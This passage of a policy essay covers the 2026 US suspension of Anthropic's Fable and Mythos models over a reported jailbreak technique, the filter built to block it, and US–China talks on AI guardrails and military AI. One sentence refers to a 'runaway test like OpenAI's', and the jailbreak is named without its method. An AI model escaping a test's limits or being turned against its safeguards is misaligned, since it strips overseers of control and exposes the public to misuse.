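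The suspension ended after Anthropic negotiated with officials. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

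Anthropic also voluntarily promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It is also working voluntarily with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

A government can therefore halt a release within days, without a treaty, a summit or a new law. This is more than any summit text has achieved, and it weakens the claim that nobody can restrain frontier developers. But the order did not create a standard. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* criticizes the lack of a set process for American approval of frontier models. Officials published no threshold that Fable had crossed, so another developer could not know what to avoid. The order also addressed the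 hazard poorly, because its terms would have allowed an American criminal to keep using the model.

The crackdown's effect on other companies may last longer. To avoid similar treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first, and released it publicly after testing with the Commerce Department. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) quotes Hassabis calling the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call". He wanted an American-led global watchdog, while Amodei proposed an agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models. Anthropic wants the rules written into strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer.

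American CFC producers reacted similarly when they expected domestic regulation. A company is better off with a predictable rule that also binds its competitors than with an unpredictable one that may apply to it alone. Anthropic already wanted stronger regulation before June, but the order gave developers a practical reason to press for it.

### Two clubs and the rivalry between their leaders

The ozone negotiations also involved economic rivals. European officials suspected that the United States wanted limits because DuPont had substitutes ready. But neither side thought CFCs would decide which of them was the stronger military power, whereas many people in Washington and Beijing think AI will. The US and Chinese governments are also each building their own group of partners.

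The American group is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Brookings reports that ten new partners, including the EU and Germany, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At that month's summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring growth in AI.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. China presents the organization as a way to help countries build their own AI, but some participants in a Brookings discussion thought it was mostly for show.

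Neither group requires its members to limit dangerous models. But in Pax Silica, access to American frontier models could serve the same purpose as the ozone treaty's trade limits. After the Fable suspension, many Pax Silica signatories wanted assurances that they would keep that access. A government that worries about losing it might accept safety rules to keep it, if the United States offered that bargain.

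The United States has already used much of this leverage on China. It restricts exports of advanced chips to protect its lead, and China could not end the restrictions by adopting a safety standard. In the ten-state example, the threat of losing trade works because a state can avoid the loss by joining. A state that loses the trade either way has no added reason to join. The export controls may still slow Chinese developers, but they do not reward China for accepting a common limit.

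The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

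On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could eventually help them agree on shared thresholds. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the warning channel, which incidents they should report, or what the other side should do next. Without agreed criteria, one government could mistake a runaway test like OpenAI's for an attack.

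Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI. That phrase does not specify what a developer must do. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

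The most specific result came from Bessent, who said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments describe it the same way, this understanding is wider than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which was only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding does not cover the release of commercial models. Shortly before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over them remained unresolved.
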